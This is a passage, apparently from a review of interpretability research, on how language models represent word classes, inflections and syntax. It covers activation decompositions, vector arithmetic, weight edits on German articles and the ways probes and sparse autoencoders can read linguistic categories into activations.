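M[i,c] is the average activation for word i in class c, and μ is the average over all words and classes. The item part α(i) is what word i adds in every class, and the class part β(c) is what class c adds to every word. The interaction γ(i,c) is the remainder. If the average activation for "walk" as a verb is just μ plus the item part for "walk" and the class part for verbs, the interaction is zero.

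### A worked example

Suppose activations have only two numbers, and the averages for "walk" and "drink" are as follows (all invented):

| | Noun | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| walk | (1, 0) | (7, 2) |
| drink | (5, 2) | (7, 0) |

The first numbers in the four cells average 5. "Walk" averages 4 and "drink" 6, so their item parts are −1 and +1. Nouns average 3 and verbs 7, so the class parts are −2 and +2. Adding the overall average and the two parts for "walk" as a verb gives 5 − 1 + 2 = 6, but the table has 7, so the interaction is +1. Going from noun to verb adds 6 for "walk" and only 2 for "drink". The class part accounts only for the average change of 4.

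The second numbers average 1 for each word and for each class, so their item and class parts are zero and the entire pattern is interaction. They still separate the two uses of each word perfectly, with a 2 meaning "verb" for "walk" and "noun" for "drink".

Houghton and colleagues report each part's share of the total squared length. Here the item part contributes 4 × 1² = 4, the class part contributes 4 × 2² = 16, and the interaction contributes 8, with 4 from the first numbers and 4 from the second. The total is 28, so the shares are 14%, 57% and 29%.

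With real data, an average over 15 or so occurrences contains chance variation, which would show up as interaction. To avoid this, Houghton and colleagues split the occurrences in half, estimated each part in both halves, and multiplied the two estimates together. Chance errors in the halves are unrelated, so on average they cancel. On artificial activations with a known interaction of 10%, they typically measured 10.1%. When there was no interaction, they wrongly detected one about 5% of the time, as expected.

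### Word-specific content in a regular language

Irregular words and idioms require word-specific knowledge, but speakers can also have such knowledge about regular combinations. They shorten "don't" more in "I don't know" than in the rarer "I don't go", an example that Houghton, Zhou and colleagues cite in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases* (2026). To find out whether a network would develop word-specific content with nothing irregular to learn, Houghton and colleagues built artificial languages with 60 words, each used in four classes. The word, its class and the context each added something to the scores of possible next tokens. In some of the languages, each combination of word and class also had its own effect. The other languages had no such effects, so they were completely regular.

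They trained small networks with one hidden layer on these languages. On the regular languages, networks with a nonlinear hidden layer still developed a detectable interaction in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Networks with a linear hidden layer cannot develop one, because a linear function of a sum is a sum of separate parts.

A single nonlinear unit is enough to show why. Suppose the unit adds its inputs and replaces negative totals with zero. "Walk" contributes 1 and "drink" 3, while "noun" contributes −2 and "verb" 0. The unit's values are then:

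| | Noun | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| walk | max(0, 1 − 2) = 0 | max(0, 1 + 0) = 1 |
| drink | max(0, 3 − 2) = 1 | max(0, 3 + 0) = 3 |

Changing noun to verb adds 1 for "walk" and 2 for "drink", even though "verb" contributes the same amount to both. Language models contain many such nonlinear steps, so we should expect some interaction between word and category regardless of what the models have learned.

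The interactions in the regular languages were tiny, however, with a median of 0.56% in the widest networks. They also weaken the link between interactions and storage, because these networks received the word and the class as separate inputs and there was nothing to remember about any particular combination. The networks were composing the two, and the interaction was a by-product. Houghton and colleagues call representations with an interaction "holistic", but we can't tell from the measurement alone whether a model stores "walk as a verb" as a unit.

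### Six language models

Houghton and colleagues then applied the same analysis to six models with 125 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Three were Pythia models, trained on about 300 billion tokens. The other three, called OPT-BabyLM, learned from a 100-million-word collection of language available to children, which they saw 20 times. The test words were 78 forms that occurred at least ten times as a noun and ten times as a verb in annotated English text. A second test used 49 nouns that occurred at least ten times as a subject and ten times as an object. These are the shares in the final layer:

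| | Item | Class | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun or verb, BabyLM | 81–84% | 5–7% | 10–13% |
| Noun or verb, Pythia | 66–69% | 8–10% | 24–25% |
| Subject or object, BabyLM | 89–90% | 4–5% | 5–7% |
| Subject or object, Pythia | 83–84% | 7–8% | 9% |

For nouns and verbs, the interaction was larger than the class part in every model. Both were small compared with the effect of context, which the averages leave out. In individual activations, the item part accounted for 19 to 38% of the variation, the class part for 1 to 3%, and the interaction for 2 to 8%. The remaining 56 to 72% depended on the surrounding text.

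Pythia's interaction for nouns and verbs was about twice as large as BabyLM's, although Pythia had about 100 times as many training tokens. This is the opposite of what we would expect if models relied more on general categories as they saw more text. But the two families also differ in design and in the kind of text they learned from, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of training.

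Learning such interactions helps a model predict the next token even for regular words. After "to drink", likely next words include "water" and "coffee", while after "a drink" they include "of" and "with". No general fact about verbs predicts "coffee". "Drink" can be an ordinary noun and verb, yet the words that follow it depend on the combination of word and part of speech. Houghton and colleagues also measured the three parts in the scores the models gave to possible next tokens, and the interaction's share differed from its share in the final layer by at most 4.5 percentage points. The interaction therefore carries through to the models' output.

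Differences in meaning probably contribute as well, since a drink is usually a liquid and drinking is an action. A noun's meaning hardly changes between subject and object, and the interaction in that test was only about a third to two thirds as large. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different words.

The interaction could also have come from the words before "drink", since nouns and verbs follow different words. Houghton and colleagues tested this by training a linear map to predict each activation from the one before it, using words outside the test set. The map's predictions accounted for 8 to 21% of the interaction in the final layer, and a nonlinear version did no better. Most of the interaction therefore depends on how the model processes the particular word.

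### Class information outside the class direction

The class part is a real regularity, since it is the change that all the words share on average, but it doesn't contain all the information about class. In the largest model of each family, Houghton and colleagues removed the direction that separates nouns from verbs on average, then trained a separate probe for each word to tell its noun uses from its verb uses. The probes were right 90% of the time for BabyLM and 94% for Pythia. For telling subjects from objects, accuracy was 80% for BabyLM and 84% for Pythia. With shuffled labels, accuracy fell to chance, about 50%.

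The worked example shows how this can happen. Its class direction is (1, 0), so removing it deletes the first number. The second number still separates the noun "walk" from the verb "walk", and does the same for "drink" but with opposite values. A single probe trained on both words couldn't use that number to tell nouns from verbs. Houghton and colleagues trained a separate probe for each word, so their result means that each word also changes in its own way, not that the models have another general "verb" direction.

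This matters for interventions that add the average change from noun to verb, which is (4, 0) in the example. Adding it to "walk" as a noun gives (5, 0), but "walk" as a verb is (7, 2). A probe for the class direction would classify the edited activation as a verb, although the model never produces that activation for "walk" in normal use. Houghton and colleagues didn't edit any activations, so we don't know how much of a model's behaviour with verbs would remain without the shared direction.

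Their result also limits what the part-of-speech and inflection probes discussed earlier can show. A probe that works on new words shows that the class part exists, but its accuracy doesn't measure how much class information the probe missed.

### Adding and subtracting inflected forms

The additive account has a well-known test. If "coding" and "dancing" each consist of a word plus the same -ing part, then

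coding − code + dance = dancing.

In the decomposition, the item and class parts cancel, so the error consists only of interactions. In the worked example, the first set of numbers gives 7 − 1 + 5 = 11 for "drink" as a verb, but the true value is 7. The error of 4 is the sum of four interactions of size 1.

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tried such sums in Llama-2-7b. On the raw activations they worked only moderately well. The researchers suspected that other information was getting in the way, so they looked only at what certain attention heads read. An attention component has many heads, each of which copies information between tokens in its own way. Token induction heads copy the exact tokens that appeared earlier in the text, and concept induction heads copy meanings. For each type, the researchers added up the matrices that determine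 what the 80 strongest heads copy, giving a single matrix L. They then checked whether

L·coding − L·code + L·dance

was closer to L·dancing than to any other word in the test.

For meaning relations, such as "Athens − Greece + China = Beijing", the concept heads raised accuracy from 47% to 80%. The token heads worked better for most changes in word form, such as "code" to "coding". Both types of head worked for noun plurals, but only the token heads worked for the verb ending -s, as in "searches". Feucht and colleagues suggest that making a noun plural changes its meaning, while the verb ending mostly reflects agreement.

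The arithmetic for "dancing" works best in a space used for copying exact tokens, which suggests that the shared part may be closer to "ends in -ing" than to a grammatical category. Irregular past tenses would be more informative, because spelling could hardly explain why "walked − walk + sing" led to "sang", if it did.

The test is also easier than the equation suggests. Feucht and colleagues looked for the nearest word only among the words of the same task, so a result could count as correct even if it was well off target. In many of the errors, the nearest word was one of the words in the sum. Because L discards much of the activation, the test could succeed in this space even if there were a large interaction elsewhere. Performance held up even when they reduced L from 4,096 dimensions to 256.

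Addition did worse in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025), which looked for a formula that would turn GPT-J's activation for a word into its activation for a related form. Multiplying by a matrix reproduced GPT-J's own results with a score of 90% across 14 morphological relations, compared with 40% for other relations, but adding a fixed vector failed. We'd expect this if part of the change depends on the word, because a matrix can change each word differently while a fixed vector changes them all in the same way. But the formula also had to map an early or middle layer to the last one, and activations change a great deal between those layers. Feucht and colleagues added and subtracted within one layer, which gives addition a better chance.

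### Plural -s and verbal -s in speech

If the same vector arithmetic works for two categories with the same ending, the shared direction may track the ending rather than the grammatical category. The plural -s of English nouns and the third-person -s of verbs are a good test case because they sound alike. Both are [s] in "cats" and "jumps", [z] in "dogs" and "runs", and [ɪz] in "dishes" and "finishes".

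Gauthier, Breiss and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent morpho-phonological representations in self-supervised speech models*, tested this in Wav2Vec, a transformer that learned from 960 hours of unlabeled English speech. They also trained a "word probe", a linear map of Wav2Vec's activations that brings recordings of the same word together and pushes different words apart. They chose 753 nouns and 52 verbs whose inflected forms are unambiguous, such as "daughters" and "gives", and computed sums like

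shirts − shirt + cheese.

They then ranked 334,008 recorded words by how close each was to the result. If a recording of "cheeses" came near the top, the analogy worked. A random direction gave an average rank of about 94,000.

The noun and verb directions each worked on the other category. Mixing the categories worsened the rank by an average of only 7.1 in the word probe and 34.7 in Wav2Vec itself. The researchers also tried pairs that only sound like inflections, such as "though" and "those" or "beside" and "besides".

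| Average rank for analogies between... | Wav2Vec | Word probe |
|---|---|---|
| real noun plurals | 6.7 | 1 |
| false noun plurals | 76 | 8.4 |
| real verb forms | 37 | 7.9 |
| false verb forms | 66 | 8.7 |

In the word probe, the false forms did nearly as well as the real ones, so the direction doesn't track the plural. But a researcher who had tested only nouns could easily have labeled it "plural".

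The direction seems to follow a general sound pattern that plurals, verbs and some uninflected words share, rather than simply tracking a final hissing sound. Starting from "bay", the noun and verb directions could lead to "bays" or "base". Both add one sound, but only "bays" follows the English rule that the ending is voiced after a voiced sound. Across 35 such choices, the word probe strongly favored the word that followed the rule, even when it wasn't an inflected form of the starting word, as with "knew" and "news".

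This finding is mainly about what a system needs to recognise spoken words. The word probe only had to tell words apart, a task that hardly requires keeping the difference between a plural noun and a singular verb. Wav2Vec was more sensitive to that difference. Verbs also have more forms to confuse, which may explain part of the gap between nouns and verbs. For example, a common error was giving "pleasing" instead of "pleases".

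### Editing German articles

German articles allow a similar test on text, because "der" marks both a masculine subject and a feminine dative or genitive. Drechsel and colleagues studied an edit that teaches a model to replace "der" with "die" in the nominative, and asked how it affects "der" in feminine phrases. If the edit changes masculine into feminine, it should not affect the dative "der Frau", because "Frau" is already feminine. But if the model has linked "der" and "die" as words, the edit may make it favor "die" there too.

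They used a method that Drechsel and Herbold introduced in *GRADIEND* (2025), which edits a model's weights and not its activations:

1. Hide the article in a sentence such as "der Hund schläft" (the dog is sleeping).
2. Compute two gradients, one for "der" and one for "die". A gradient gives, for each weight, how the model's error would change if that weight changed slightly. The difference between the two shows which weights would have to change for the model to prefer the other article.
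3. Train a small network on many such sentences to compress the gradient g for the wrong article into one number and rebuild the difference from it:

   h = tanh(u·g + a)

   edit = h·v + b

4. Set h to 1 or −1, depending on the direction of the swap, and add a small multiple of the edit to the model's weights.

Drechsel and colleagues considered only edits that preserved at least 99% of a model's performance on neutral text. This table shows how many percentage points the "der" to "die" edit, learned from nominative sentences, changed the probability of "die" in six models.

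| Model | Masculine nominative (trained) | Feminine dative | Feminine genitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GermanBERT | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| GBERT | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| ModernGBERT | 10.67 | 7.28 | 3.09 |
| EuroBERT | 7.36 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| GermanGPT-2 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| LLaMA | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The edit spread to the feminine phrases in every model, though by very different amounts, and some shifts are too small to matter in practice. In ModernGBERT, "die" also gained 1.26 points in the neutral text, so some of the spread in that model is a general shift towards "die".

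The reverse edit, from feminine to masculine, is more telling. It should turn the dative "der" into "dem" and so make "der" less likely, but "der" became more likely in five of the six models. Llama-3.2-3B was the exception, which Drechsel and colleagues take as a possible sign that larger models memorise less. I am cautious about that trend because they had to give this model an added classifier that reads the following words, since a left-to-right model can't see the noun when it predicts the article.

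They also compared the 1,000 weights that each edit changed most. For edits that swap the same two articles in different genders or cases, the highest overlap between any two edits averaged 75 to 90%, depending on the articles, compared with 39% in a control group. They conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations between articles and contexts.

The overlap doesn't prove this. A model that worked out gender and case perfectly would still have to choose one of six articles at the end, and the weights that favour "die" over "der" at that step could serve every gender and case. An edit could change only this last step and affect other genders and cases while leaving the rule intact. Training did include sentences where the article should stay the same, but these only trained the method to assign them an h near zero. Once h is set to 1 and the edit is in the weights,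 it acts on every sentence.

The control group may be better evidence. Its four edits cover the feminine and neuter in the accusative and dative, where all four articles differ, so it seems to include the same change of gender twice, once as "die" to "das" and once as "der" to "dem". If both edits changed a single gender variable in the model, they should share many weights. The highest overlap in this group was only 27 to 52%, depending on the model, so edits have more in common when they share articles than when they share a grammatical change. But two random sets of 1,000 weights from GermanBERT's 109 million would almost never share even one, so the overlap may also reflect some shared grammar.

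Testing the model on a made-up noun would distinguish between the explanations more directly. If a text introduces "ein neuer Wug", the ending of "neuer" shows that "Wug" is masculine. A model that follows gender and case should write "mit dem Wug" (with the wug), even though it can't have memorised any article for this noun.

### Assembling words from tokens

When a tokenizer splits a word, the model has to combine the pieces before it can use any stored information about the whole word. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied this step mainly in Llama-2-7b. They took words that exist as single tokens, split them artificially, and compared the activation at the last piece with the activation for the intact word. They measured the match by cosine similarity near the end of the model, which is 1 when the two activations point in the same direction.

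Some splits work much better than others. "Po" plus "or" scores 0.91 for "poor", but "err" plus "or" scores only 0.48 for "error". Both words end in the same token, so the difference must come from what the model passes forward from the first token. Scores also differ between words that share a first token, such as "folder" ("fo" plus "lder", 0.94) and "food" ("fo" plus "od", 0.51).

Busigin and Pinter patched single components from the successful split into the failed one and measured how much closer the result came to the successful word. In pairs like "poor" and "error", patching the attention output in the model's second layer closed 53% of the gap. In pairs like "folder" and "food", it closed only 1%, while patching the feed-forward output in the same layer closed 53%. This points to a division of labour:

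1. Attention carries a signal about the first token to the last token. Three of the layer's heads do most of this.
2. The feed-forward component combines the signal with the last token to form something close to the activation for the whole word.

The attention signal doesn't yet represent the whole word, since it aligns only weakly with the word's embedding and is nearly the same for "folder" and "food". The same patch closed only 6% of the gap for ordinary pairs of words like "the cat" and "a cat", so the signal isn't just what attention does with any two neighbouring tokens.

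Longer words need more steps because the middle tokens relay information from the first one. Even so, the first seven of the model's 32 layers closed 80% of the gap for six-token words. The two stages appeared in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested. The process took up to ten layers in models that learn a separate code for each position in the text, and mostly one to five in models that encode the distance between tokens.

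### Tokens and morphemes

A model could identify a word from its tokens without composing it from morphemes, the smallest parts of a word that have a meaning or grammatical function. For example, it could combine the tokens "sh" and "own" to identify "shown", then rely entirely on what it has stored about that word. Composing "shown" from morphemes would mean working out its meaning and grammar from "show" and the participle ending -n.

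Busigin and Pinter's examples show how far apart the two can be:

| Split | Cut between stem and ending? | Similarity to the whole word |
|---|---|---|
| "sh" + "own" | no | 0.96 |
| "show" + "n" | yes | 0.29 |
| "c" + "ried" | no | 0.92 |
| "cr" + "ied" | no | 0.29 |

The model fails on "shown" when the word is split into its morphemes, "show" plus "n", which should be the easiest split if the model built the word from them. It seems to treat "n" as the start of a new word and predicts continuations like "ights", as in "nights". It fails in the same way on "advance" plus "d" but succeeds on "ad" plus "vanced". The researchers picked these extreme cases because the two splits differed so much, so they don't show how often splitting at a morpheme boundary hurts. The splits are also artificial, since the tokenizer normally keeps "shown" whole and the model had little reason to learn what a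 separate "n" after "show" means.

A broader comparison leaves the role of morphemes uncertain. Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, added the activations of two tokens, such as "li" and "mit", and used a rotation learned from other words to match the sum to the whole word's activation. In all six models, this worked better for words with internal structure, like "prepared", than for words without it, like "limit". But they chose the splits at random from those the vocabulary allowed, so "numeric" could be "numer" plus "ic", "num" plus "eric" or "n" plus "umeric". Only "numer" plus "ic" separates the suffix. The advantage could therefore come from other properties of complex words, such as distinctive endings that identify them wherever the word is split.

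The models also differed in how they combined tokens. In Gemma 2 and Aya, adding the activations of two tokens processed separately gave a good match in most layers. In the Llama models, it gave a moderate match at the embeddings and almost none in later layers, unless the model had processed both tokens together. That fits Busigin and Pinter's account, in which the last token needs a signal from the first. Comparing "numer" plus "ic" with "num" plus "eric" would show whether splitting at a morpheme boundary helps.

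## How a linguistic theory can be read into activations

Most of the studies described so far began with a category grammarians had already defined, such as plural or past tense, and looked for it in a model. Such a search can appear to succeed even if the model divides language differently. The researcher's theory can shape the result through the annotated text that trains a probe, the assumptions behind an SAE, or the choice of a label.

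### What the annotation lets a probe find

A probe can only predict the labels it was trained on. Bondielli and colleagues used 17 part-of-speech tags, with a single tag for singular and plural common nouns, so a probe trained on them can't distinguish "dog" from "dogs". The 45 tags in Hewitt and Liang's data separate the two. The schemes also differ on "has" in "the dog has chased the cat". The 17-tag scheme labels it an auxiliary, while the 45-tag scheme gives it the same tag as "chases". A probe could do well on either scheme, so its score wouldn't show which grouping the model uses.

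The same problem affects sentence structure. Dependency annotation links each word to another word, its head. Universal Dependencies (UD), a scheme designed to be consistent across languages, links content words directly to each other. A variant called Surface-Syntactic UD (SUD) makes function words such as "has" and "from" the heads. Kulmizev and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, asked which of the two suits language models better. In "The dog has chased the cat from the room", the schemes put these numbers of links between pairs of words:

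| Pair | UD | SUD |
|---|---|---|
| dog, has | 2 | 1 |
| dog, chased | 1 | 2 |
| chased, from | 2 | 1 |
| chased, room | 1 | 2 |

In UD, "dog" is the subject of "chased". In SUD it is the subject of "has", the word that agrees with it. Kulmizev and colleagues used a structural probe, which learns a matrix B so that the distance between the activations of two words,

d(u, v) = ‖B(h_u − h_v)‖²,

comes close to the number of links between them. Training on UD pulls "dog" towards "chased", and training on SUD pulls it towards "has". Programs can convert one kind of tree into the other with few errors, so activations that contain enough information for one probably contain enough for both.

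According to *Schrödinger's Tree* (2021), UD and SUD did about equally well on some treebanks, while others strongly favoured one of them. The preferences depended on tree shape, the probe, tokenization and morphology. *Syntactic Substitutability as Unsupervised Dependency Syntax* (2022) came to the opposite conclusion about BERT. Its method, which extracts trees without training a probe, recovered 59.0% of the links in SUD and 46.4% in UD.

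That gap may be weak evidence about BERT, because SUD trees have shorter links on average. In the sentence about the dog, a program that uses no grammar and links every word to the next one gets five of SUD's eight links right (63%) and four of UD's (50%). The paper also reports that its method brought a larger improvement on SUD than on UD. This is better evidence, because a program that only links neighbours wouldn't produce that difference.

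A probe trained on one theory can bring that theory's assumptions into a test of another. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) tests an idea from Minimalist syntax, that speakers build sentences in chunks called phases, but measures distances with a probe trained on UD trees. The differences between conditions were about 5 to 20% of a typical distance. If two constructions have the same distance in UD, the probe wasn't trained to separate them, so a difference between them could support the Minimalist theory. Finding no difference would be hard to interpret, because the probe may have discarded information that isn't used in UD trees. *Derivational Probing* (2025) likewise warns that its probe may not generalize to grammars that group words into phrases instead of linking them in pairs.

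### How an SAE can create categories

SAEs have this problem too, even though they don't need annotated text. An SAE has to describe each activation with a few separate items, so it will find such items even where the model has none.

In the 1970s the linguist John Robert Ross argued that English has a continuum between verbs and nouns. In "his refusing the offer", for example, "refusing" has a possessor like a noun and an object like a verb. Suppose a model represents such a continuum, with activations spread evenly along a quarter circle from the clearest verbs at 0° to the clearest nouns at 90°. Nothing divides these words into groups. Now train an SAE with three latents, only one of which can be active at a time. The best directions are 15°, 45° and 75°, and a word at angle θ whose nearest latent is at angle d has a loss of

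sin²(θ − d).

This averages 0.023 and never exceeds 0.067, so the SAE preserves about 98% of the squared length. A researcher would see three latents with separate lists of words and could label them "verb", "verbal noun" and "noun". Yet words at 29° and 31° activate different latents even though they have nearly identical activations in the model. The researcher could discover this by comparing the original activations near a boundary, but not from the latents alone.

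The example is plausible. *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) describes the linguistic representations in language models as "at most near-discrete", unlike the discrete categories of theoretical linguistics. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) shows how an SAE can still cover a curved concept with a group of latents. A label on one of those latents would then describe only part of the curve.

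SAE designs also differ in what they assume about concepts. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out what a concept must look like for a single latent to capture it. SAEs that set negative scores to zero need a flat boundary between the concept and everything else. TopK SAEs can handle some curved boundaries, but they assume that every concept takes up the same number of dimensions. Some concepts don't fit these assumptions, such as the days of the week, which models can arrange in a circle. In experiments with such concepts, a new design found some that the standard designs missed. A grammatical category may therefore be in the model even if a TopK SAE has no latent for it.

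Good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE found the right features either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time, so they could check which ones the SAEs recovered. When all features were equally common, three of four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one of the three found only 3. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK then found 43% of the features and the others found 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. This suggests that an SAE is more likely to recover a category like the plural, which occurs in almost every paragraph, than a rare one like the English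 subjunctive.

### Why a plural latent may skip "children"

The preference for few active latents also causes feature absorption, the problem mentioned earlier in which a narrower latent takes the place of a broader one. Suppose a model represents "children" as the sum of a direction p for "plural" and a direction c for the word itself, at right angles and each with strength 1. An SAE can describe "children" exactly in two ways:

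| Latents in the dictionary | Active on "children" | Total strength |
|---|---|---|
| p and c | both | 2 |
| p and (p + c)/√2 | only the second | 1.41 |

The second dictionary uses fewer latents and less total activation, so training favours it. But its "plural" latent has to stay inactive on "children", because the latent for that word already includes the plural direction.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found this in a simulation with four features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but it learned the merged version when one feature could occur only with another, as "children" occurs only with "plural". They also proved that merging lowers the loss in the second case.

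Chanin and colleagues' main example from a real model concerns spelling. In Gemma-2-2B, latent 6510 is active on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short", which has its own latent, 1085. The direction of 1085 is only a fifth as similar to a "starts with S" probe as that of 6510, but 1085 is about five times as strong on "short", so it supplies about as much first-letter information. When they removed the part of 1085 that it shares with the probe, switching the latent off no longer had much effect on the model's answer about the first letter. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. They tested only first letters, so it is less certain how often absorption affects grammatical latents, but grammatical categories have the same structure that causes it.

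Absorption could easily be mistaken for evidence of words-and-rules theory. Suppose an SAE has a "plural" latent for most nouns and separate latents for "men", "women", "children" and "people". The theory would explain this as a rule for regular plurals and memory for irregular ones, but word frequency could also explain it, because English irregular plurals are very common words and SAEs tend to give common words their own latents. A researcher could check whether equally common regular plurals, such as "years" and "things", also have separate latents. If they do, frequency explains the pattern better than irregularity.

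### Different seeds, different latents

The latents an SAE learns depend partly on the seed, a setting that determines the random numbers training starts from. The seed shouldn't matter much if SAEs simply uncovered a model's features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the seed and matched their latents. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same latent in the other SAE. By this measure, 30% of the latents were shared for an SAE with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, and 42% for one with about 33,000 on Pythia-160M. Across nine SAEs of the latter kind, about 35% of the latents appeared in only one.

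Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and the overlap also depended on the SAE's design. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs that set negative scores to zero found that over 90% of latents recurred. The figures therefore don't apply to SAEs in general, but they do show that a particular latent may not recur.

A later study gives a more encouraging picture for grammar. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent reappeared. The average was 75%, though their test was looser, since it compared only decoder directions. Most latents came back either nearly always or almost never, and the two groups had different explanations:

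| Word in the automatic explanation | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|
| "substring" | 38.9% | 11.3% |
| "phrase" | 4.1% | 32.0% |

Stable latents more often had explanations about syntactic roles and constructions, so latents with grammatical labels may be more stable than average. Removing stable latents also damaged the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones.

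Together, the unstable latents covered much the same region of the activations in every SAE, so they weren't just noise, but each SAE divided the region differently. In Pythia-70M, Solinsky and Pakhomov found separate plural latents that lean towards people, objects and the arts. An SAE trained with another seed might divide the same plurals differently. If so, the model would have plural information, but the three kinds of plural would come from the SAE. Retraining the SAE with several seeds would test this.

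### Grammatical labels in untrained networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing about grammar, so it makes a good control. Solinsky and Pakhomov's SAEs explained 80 to 90% of the variance in nearly every part of Pythia-70M, and about as much in an untrained copy. They calculated that if the untrained activations were pure noise, an SAE with 32 active latents could explain at most about 6%. That limit is too low, because keeping the 32 largest of 512 random numbers captures about a third of the variance. But 80 to 90% is still far more than a third, so the untrained network's activations must have some structure.

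That structure comes from the text. An untrained model gives each token a random embedding, but the embedding is the same every time the token occurs. An SAE can therefore give each common token its own latent. If the 8,000 most common tokens made up 90% of a text, 8,000 such latents would account for roughly 90% of the variation in the embeddings.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether latents from random networks would also get good labels. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each of 100 latents per SAE, a language model wrote an explanation, then used it to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated the latent. In the larger models, explanations for random networks scored about as well as those for trained ones, but in Pythia-70M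 the explanations for random networks scored lower. When each occurrence of a token got a new random embedding, scores fell to near chance, which confirms that the latents depended on recognising tokens.

Suppose a latent in a random network is active only on "dogs". "The plural noun dogs" would be a correct explanation of it, and the label "plural noun" would fit every passage that activates it. Heap and colleagues found that latents in random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in trained networks covered more tokens in later layers. This difference could expose cases like "dogs", since a late-layer latent that responds to hundreds of different plural nouns would be hard to attribute to chance.

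They also tested a version with trained embeddings and random weights everywhere else. This is the most useful control for grammar because a trained model's embeddings already contain plural latents. If a "plural noun" latent in layer 4 does no better than its counterpart in this version, the later layers may only be passing on information already in the embeddings.

Korznikov and colleagues randomized parts of the SAE instead of the model. Some of their SAEs had random, fixed decoder directions, and some had a random encoder. In others, each decoder direction could move only slightly, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These restricted SAEs scored about as well as normal ones on automatic interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on tests of whether single latents match known concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and on targeted edits of the model's output (0.73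 against 0.72).

This shows that such scores can't establish that a latent's direction has a special role in the model, but the restricted SAEs weren't entirely random. If a direction keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction, 36% of its squared length can come from training. An SAE with fixed directions can also learn when each latent should be active, which is mostly what a label describes. The label "plural noun" could be a fair description of when a latent is active even if its direction has no special role.

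### The first familiar term

Latents often fit several descriptions, and someone looking for grammar may notice only the grammatical one. Paulo and Belrose report an automatically generated explanation of one latent, "Definite articles and other words commonly used in formal and legal language", which scored 0.91 out of 1. A grammarian could easily shorten this to "definite article", but the latent might ignore "the" in a recipe. The closest latent in their other SAE responded to punctuation and short connecting words, and its explanation scored 0.46.

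A better example is the latent they describe as responding to adverbs of frequency, such as "often" and "sometimes". Both SAEs had it, with a similarity of 0.97 and scores of 0.94 and 0.99. But "words about how often something happens" is a rival label that doesn't involve grammar. Testing the latent on "frequent" and "rarity" would help to separate the two labels, because these words are about how often something happens but aren't adverbs.

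How researchers choose latents can also suggest a label before anyone reads the examples. Brinkmann and colleagues selected latents with grammatical probes, and Solinsky and Pakhomov looked for latents whose activations differed between "man" and "men". Both methods are reasonable, since nobody can read every latent. But a reader who knows that a latent came from a search for grammatical number will probably look for number in its examples.

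Interventions don't remove this risk. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes locating a mechanism from confirming that it implements a general linguistic rule.

### Linguists disagree about the categories

Even a perfect test needs a definition of the category, and linguists don't agree on one for "subject" or "noun". In 2010 the typologist Martin Haspelmath distinguished descriptive categories from comparative concepts. A descriptive category belongs to the grammar of one language. The English subject, for example, normally comes before the verb, agrees with it and takes the form "she" instead of "her". A comparative concept is a definition linguists create to compare languages, such as "the one who performs the action", and no speaker needs to have it in mind. In Haspelmath's view, English and Icelandic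 subjects may be similar but aren't instances of one category.

Other linguists think some categories are universal. Frederick Newmeyer replied to Haspelmath that comparing languages requires categories that hold across them. Mark Baker had earlier proposed universal definitions of word classes. Roughly, he defined verbs as the words that take a subject, and nouns as the words that let us identify something as the same thing, as in "the same dog".

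The Icelandic question "Leiddust henni strákarnir?" shows what each side implies for a "subject" feature. It means "Did she find the boys boring?" and is literally "bored her the-boys".

| | "henni" (her) | "strákarnir" (the boys) |
|---|---|---|
| Has the position of a subject | yes | no |
| Has the case that subjects usually have | no | yes |
| Agrees with the verb | no | yes |

Suppose a latent in a multilingual model is active on English subjects. If "subject" is a universal category defined by position, the latent should also be active on the Icelandic "henni". If it is active on "strákarnir" instead, "subject" is the wrong label, and "noun that the verb agrees with" may be a better one. If subjects are specific to each language, the label "English subject" makes no prediction about Icelandic, so neither outcome would count as an error, though the latent's response would still show how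 the model relates the two grammars. A third label, "person who has the feeling", also predicts activity on "henni", so further tests would be needed to distinguish it from "subject".

Universal Dependencies (UD) uses the same "noun" tag for all its languages, so a probe trained on English nouns can be tested on Turkish ones. If the probe transfers, it may have found a universal category, or it may have found only a feature for people, things and places, which most nouns in both languages name. "Arrival" and "arrive" would make a better test, because they describe the same event but only "arrival" is a noun.

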